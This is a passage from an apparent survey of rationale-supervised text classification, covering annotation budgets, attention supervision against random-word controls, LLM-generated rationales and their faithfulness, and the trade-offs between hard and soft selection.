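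Training needs more gold rationales. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, gold rationales for a quarter of the MultiRC training texts raised a hard selector's token F1 from 23.9 to 55.4, close to the 59.4 it reached with gold rationales for all of them. Their own method uses the annotations to find misleading cues, which are runs of words that a selector trained without gold rationales picks but annotators do not. It then trains the predictor to treat those words as uninformative. With additional texts generated by replacing the cues, the method's results on MultiRC improved as the share of texts with gold rationales rose to 15%, then declined.

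Mendez Guzman and colleagues report that two attention-based methods reached state-of-the-art results with human rationales for less than 10% of the documents. One is HELAS, from *Human-like Explanation for Text Classification With Limited Attention Supervision* (Zhang, Sen and colleagues, 2021), which is designed to classify texts and predict human-like attention weights together. The other is from *MARTA* (Arous, Dolamic and colleagues, 2021). The 10% figure is doubtful for MARTA, because its experiment on the amount of supervision varied the share of correct class labels, from 10 to 90%, not the share of rationales.

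MARTA is useful because it can be trained on the work of unreliable annotators. It estimates each worker's reliability during training and gives more weight to the labels and rationales of those who agree with the emerging consensus. Arous and colleagues collected 4,488 judgements on 1,413 Wikipedia articles, each with a supporting excerpt, at 16 cents per judgement, or about $720 in all. MARTA found 71.1% of the sentences that the workers had marked, 45.1 points more than the attention model alone. Its precision was only 21.7%, partly because it tends to highlight several relevant sentences where a worker picks one.

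In *Less is More*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2020) also try to reduce the cost of human attention labels, using counterfactual reasoning to improve the labels automatically. They report better results than with methods that require more annotation.

### When human rationales improve the model

Carton and colleagues removed words from the human rationales for MultiRC, or added irrelevant ones, to see which errors mattered. The rationales gave better accuracy than the full text until about 40% of their words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, however, the benefit disappeared once more than about a tenth of the words were missing. These results suggest that developers who are unsure about length should choose longer rationales and ask annotators to mark all the evidence.

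Some human rationales mislead the classifier. On MultiRC, BERT answered incorrectly for about a quarter of them when it read only the rationale. It would have answered 27% of those cases correctly with the full text. Excluding the misleading rationales from training did not help, perhaps because too few rationales were left.

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a control missing from earlier work. They trained BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, to classify texts while directing the models' attention towards words that people had marked. For the control, they replaced the marked words with an equal number of random words, chosen from outside the human rationales where possible. The random words often improved classification about as much, probably because any extra target makes it harder for a model to memorize a small training set. Both versions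 helped most when the training set was small.

Human rationales did better when the data contained a strong misleading cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and, in 75% of them, changed the punctuation so that exclamation marks indicated a positive review and question marks a negative one. On unaltered reviews, BERT then had an F1 of 0.55 without attention training, 0.57 with random words and 0.83 with human rationales. But all three versions scored almost zero when the punctuation pointed to the wrong class, so even the version trained with human rationales still used the cue.

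They also explained the trained models with SHAP, which estimates a Shapley value for each word. On the ordinary datasets, the SHAP scores did not agree more closely with the human rationales when attention did. Training can therefore make an attention highlight more plausible without any sign that the classifier relies more on the highlighted words.

### Rationales written by language models

A language model can now mark the evidence in place of a person. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had four models classify texts and, when the answer was right, list the words that supported it. On English sentences about films, the lists from three models matched the annotators' choices moderately well (kappa of 0.53 to 0.60), while the fourth model reached 0.32 to 0.35. They also tested layer-wise relevance propagation,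 which uses a model's internal activity to trace its output back to the input words. The resulting scores matched the annotators' choices little better than chance.

The models did not solve the problem of length. At first they listed about 80% of the words in each film-review sentence, while people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle then gave them the number of words annotators had marked in that sentence, which uses more information from the gold rationales than a single average for the dataset would. The researchers set no limit for news articles about forced labor, and agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.44 depending on the model and the type of abuse. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better.

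When Brandl and Eberle masked the listed words, the models' confidence fell by similar amounts whether people, the models themselves or relevance propagation had chosen them. The models' lists were thus about as faithful to the models' decisions as people's lists were. The models' lists can still serve as cheap annotations for training or testing another classifier, but this result is a reason not to present them as explanations of the models' own decisions.

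*Learning to Explain* uses language-model rationales in this way to train a network that scores tokens from BERT's attention. The network was trained on words that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had marked in film sentences and ungrammatical sentences. On hateful posts, a task it had not trained on, it had a token F1 of 0.473 against human rationales, compared with 0.396 for the best of 13 existing methods. A new task may therefore not need its own human rationales, but the test was not entirely free of them because the annotation process had been calibrated on the same collection of posts. The network could also vary the length of its highlights, while the other methods had to mark nine tokens each time.

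### Whether substitutes weaken the case for soft selection

Easily obtained annotations weaken the case for soft selection, mainly because they help with hard selection's greatest weakness, selector collapse. Fifty annotated texts would usually reveal a collapsed selector, even one with normal accuracy, and the developer could then discard that training run. Rationales from a language model may be good enough for this check, since the difference between a working selector and a collapsed one is large.

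Training on marked words also has a more certain effect on a hard selector than on an attention model. Once the selector learns to pick those words, the predictor receives only them. An attention model can learn to shift its weights to the same words and still use the rest of the text, as the SHAP results suggest.

The evidence suggests that classifiers are more accurate when they receive the full text. Carton and colleagues' hard selector, even when trained on human rationales, was less accurate than an ordinary BERT on MultiRC and e-SNLI. Their most accurate rationale models on all three datasets gave the predictor the full text, with a tag on each word showing whether the selector had chosen it. On MultiRC, this raised accuracy to 71.2%, compared with 68.1% for BERT and 67.0% for the hard selector. However, giving the predictor the full text removes the guarantee that unselected words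 had no influence.
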